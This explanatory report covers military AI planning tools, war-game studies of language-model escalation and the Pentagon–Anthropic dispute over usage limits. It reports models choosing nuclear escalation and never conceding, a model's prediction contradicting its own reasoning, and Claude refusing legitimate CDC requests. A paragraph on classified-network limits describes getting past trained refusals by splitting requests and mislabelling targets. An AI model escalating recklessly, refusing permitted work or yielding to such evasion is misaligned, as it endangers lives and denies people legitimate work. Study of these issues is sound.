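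Errors in the drafts are more dangerous. Bryce Goodman, who led the program for the DIU, told the magazine that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through the middle of Australia. A simulation with an accurate map would catch that mistake, but it would miss a wrong assumption about whether the enemy will fire on the convoy, because it has to be given an assumption about that before it can run.

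Scale AI promised that its agents would be "always under human oversight". Dan Tadross, its head of public sector business, told the magazine that the operator would move from being "in the loop", closely managing a single process, to being "on the loop", applying judgment to the options that the agents generate. In the island example, the officer would spend less time on the port's capacity and more on the choice between convoy and airlift. But an officer who never saw the port data is less likely to notice if it is wrong or if the agents left out a fourth option.

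### What the military has fielded since

Indo-Pacific Command brought Thunderforge into its annual Pacific Sentry exercise in the spring of 2025. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One that his staff was already using a language model to assess courses of action, and that he wanted it to eventually help them understand a fight in progress. The command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June.

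By October 2026 both commands were using the system, according to the news summary *Media Monitor* (2026), which reports that agents build a simulation scenario in hours, a task that used to take specialist programmers weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised a September 2025 agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million, for tools that sift data and assist decisions. It is unclear how much of that money is for Thunderforge.

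In the best-known measure of success, planning teams with AI agents finished mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what its task requires, 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. The number deserves some caution because it appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's e-book, and *Media Monitor* credits the test only to "a leading defense research organization". Neither gives the number of teams or explains who judged quality.

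Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a more measured account from a military staff that tried AI on its own plans. AI helped officers analyze courses of action, but it was useful only after they had built a framework for it to reason in and kept people at the center of the wargame. The article warns that AI is not "plug-and-play". Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, likewise reports that some of the services' early results with AI have fallen short of the hype.

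### What language models do in simulated crises

Military staff can check a port's capacity much more easily than they can check a model's advice about when to threaten an enemy and when to back down. The evidence on such advice comes mainly from war games. Rivera and colleagues tested several models in 2024 and found that none showed a significant move toward de-escalation, but those models are now several generations old.

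In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a more complex game. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in each game two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

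The models chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores from −95 to 1,000 that Payne gave them. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and showed the change only to the affected side. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of nuclear escalation.

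| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Both of its all-out wars happened when the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. It did so once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

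Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in the 21 games. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate against rivals rose from zero in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the scenarios themselves may explain some of the difference.

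The forecasts matter most for a planning tool, because planners have to predict what the enemy will do. In open-ended games Claude's predictions missed by an average of only 85 points on the scale, but under deadlines the models sometimes failed badly. In one game Gemini wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2's repeated false threats might hide a real strike, yet it predicted only a threat and lost to a nuclear attack on that turn. An officer who read only the prediction, and not the reasoning, would have missed the warning.

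### Why officers may decide differently

Officers make the final decisions in Thunderforge, whereas the models made them in Payne's game. Officers can reject a reckless option, they answer to superiors and the law, and they know that real people would die. The game may also have discouraged restraint, because every contest ended with a winner and a model may have treated a concession only as a step toward losing.

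How researchers frame the question also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models in a contest between two invented countries. Several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would tell an officer who asked it directly.

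The games are still relevant, because a model can affect a decision that it does not make. Thunderforge tests plans against a simulated enemy. If a language model plays that enemy and never concedes anything, any plan that relies on the enemy backing down will do badly in the comparison. The officers would still make the choice, but they would base it on misleading results. Time pressure could make this worse, because a staff with an hour left is least able to check a model's reasoning, and GPT-5.2's behavior also changed when it faced a deadline.

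It is uncertain whether officers would defer to a model. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a US–China crisis to models and to national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive. This suggests that experts would reject some of a model's advice, but the study compared the two groups' own choices and did not test how experts respond to advice. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a trial of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help.

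A better test would present the same crisis to two groups of officers, give only one group a model's advice, and compare their decisions. NATO has begun to study people and models together. *From Strategy to Code* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes its first wargame experiment of this kind, held in Norway that November. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon is adopting AI for decisions without properly evaluating it first. The armed forces have not waited for such tests. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in that year's war with Iran.

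## The Pentagon contracts of July 2025 and the 2026 dispute over limits

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work. The next stage was to put the models on classified networks, and a dispute over the terms led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic in March 2026.

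### What the July 2025 contracts required

The announcement included few details about the companies' duties. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, has many more, drawn from over 400 pages of records the outlet sued to obtain.

All four contracts allowed the Pentagon to give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would provide their best models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on what future models might do. Google would also report on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an invented scenario.

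The work went beyond selling software. A company that receives military test questions can find out where its model fails and train it to do better. The contracts described this as "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close work cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits. Autonomous systems aren't necessarily weapons, but outsiders can't check what the companies built because the government blacked out the descriptions of items it later added to the contracts.

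The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that new capabilities would not surprise the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change and was now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts had so far offered little evidence and favored risks that suited their business, such as an AI arms race. She wanted independent assessors to do the forecasting instead. Those assessors would need the companies to give them access to unreleased models, but a company that sells to the Pentagon has an obvious reason to play down its product's everyday errors.

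### The "any lawful use" term and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its terms for military customers well beyond the exceptions it announced in 2024. By January 2026, those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

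On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by instructing the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not anticipated AI. For example, an agency might lawfully collect public posts and commercial records about millions of people but have too few analysts to read most of them, which protects people's privacy in practice. With AI, the agency could read them all and compile a profile of each person without any change in the law.

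The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military action, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two bans if officials called the company in real time to ask. That arrangement would work poorly for an officer facing incoming missiles. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

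On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from defense systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was a danger to the military and also that the military could not do without it.

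Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The following morning Michael, whose memo justified the designations, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

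### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Company spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions.

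The first two limits sound almost the same as those the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic, but the details may differ. OpenAI's July 2026 standards do not require a person to approve each action, so they might allow a weapon that chose its own targets within bounds set by people, while Anthropic's ban would probably exclude it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in the deal as "safety theater", though he was speaking of a rival that had just replaced his company. The contract's "System Oversight" section might settle the question, but the government blacked out all of it.

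Google and xAI also made follow-up agreements to put their models on classified networks. The documents released for those two companies contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, which may contain one. Hegseth's January instruction applied to all AI contracts, and both agreements probably include the "any lawful use" term.

### Two courts, two rulings

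Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the laws Hegseth had used send challenges to different places. The table compares the outcomes.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
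| What that party might do to the product | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, because nothing suggested that it would sabotage its own model. She noted that the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic, and it later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin's ruling also covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

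The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the 2018 law's broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that trains a model to decline certain tasks does both, even if its motives are good. Anthropic replied that it could not alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. But the military needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

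Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On her reading, it does not cover a supplier that openly states and enforces its restrictions. The law's history partly supports her. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that the law's only earlier public use was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

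Henderson's argument is stronger. The phrase "any person" widens the group that can pose a risk, but it does not define manipulation. The majority's definition would also cover practically every frontier AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. It would cover OpenAI, for example, because Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. The law does require the secretary to find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

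The courts disagreed only partly because they were applying different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, yet the two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing Pentagon business, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had also been in place for years without trouble, and that officials first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public.

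The timing can't settle this, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public statement. Michael's memo is better evidence. In it, he complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and had grown more hostile in the press, which supports Lin's view that speech was a major reason. He also cited the restrictions themselves, so the Pentagon might have taken some action even against a company that refused quietly.

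### The best argument on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that if it depends on a model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation, soldiers may die before anyone can replace the model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes a related point in response to Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

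Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Its lawyer made this point at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier. Ending the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from products it buys from Palantir and others, but the Pentagon could have required those contractors to use models without the two restrictions. That would have protected operations without labeling an American company a security risk.

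The label also affects other suppliers. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, likewise argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling gives the government a way to coerce suppliers in contract talks.

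On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

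### Three ways to keep a limit on a classified network

A supplier can write a limit into the contract, train the model to refuse, or have its own staff watch how the customer uses the model. Even if a contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans, a unit on a classified network could begin asking a model to build profiles of protesters from their posts and travel records.

The contract clause makes this a breach. If the supplier finds out, it can object, go to court or refuse to provide the next model, but it may never find out. Lin's order describes Anthropic's limits on military use as purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything.

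Because a trained refusal is part of the model, it works even on a network that the supplier can't see into, and it might stop the unit's first request. But the model has only the information the user provides. If the unit asks for one profile at a time and describes each person as a foreign agent, every request may look like ordinary intelligence work.

Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The D.C. Circuit's majority cited refusals of government requests as support for the Pentagon's decision. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, so officials can look for refusals they dislike and ask the supplier to remove them.

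One of the released documents suggests that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to do this in advance. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract version, P00003, in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003.

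OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause was in the signed contract. Evans said the released text was an earlier draft by the Pentagon, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording before signing. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. If the text was only a draft, as OpenAI says, the Pentagon still asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

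Company staff can notice things a model misses. An engineer working beside the unit might learn that the supposed foreign agents are protesters in Ohio. OpenAI's 27 February contract provides for its engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations, but their stated job is to help government employees set up and use the system. It is unclear whether they may stop a use or report it to OpenAI's management, and secrecy rules would normally prevent them from telling the public. They also can't watch every user on a large network.

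These methods work best in combination. Staff can discover a breach that the model missed, and the contract gives the company grounds to act on what they report. OpenAI appears to have some form of all three. Anthropic had a contract clause and a trained model but could not see how the military used Claude. This became important when reports linked Claude to real operations.

### What is known about Claude in operations

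In 2024, the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to an April court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The order did not name the operations.

Press reports in Anthropic's court filings connect Claude to the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny recounts that, according to those reports, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Michael's memo cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. It is unclear what Claude did in the raid.

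In March, according to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing campaign in Iran, including for "target identification". That phrase could cover anything from sorting satellite images to proposing what to bomb. Hegseth's ban allowed up to six months of continued service, so it did not rule out this use. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

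In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. On 10 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon's technology chief had confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic. The next day, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were close to moving the rest. It is unclear whether they met the October target. The break may also have been incomplete, since Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos.
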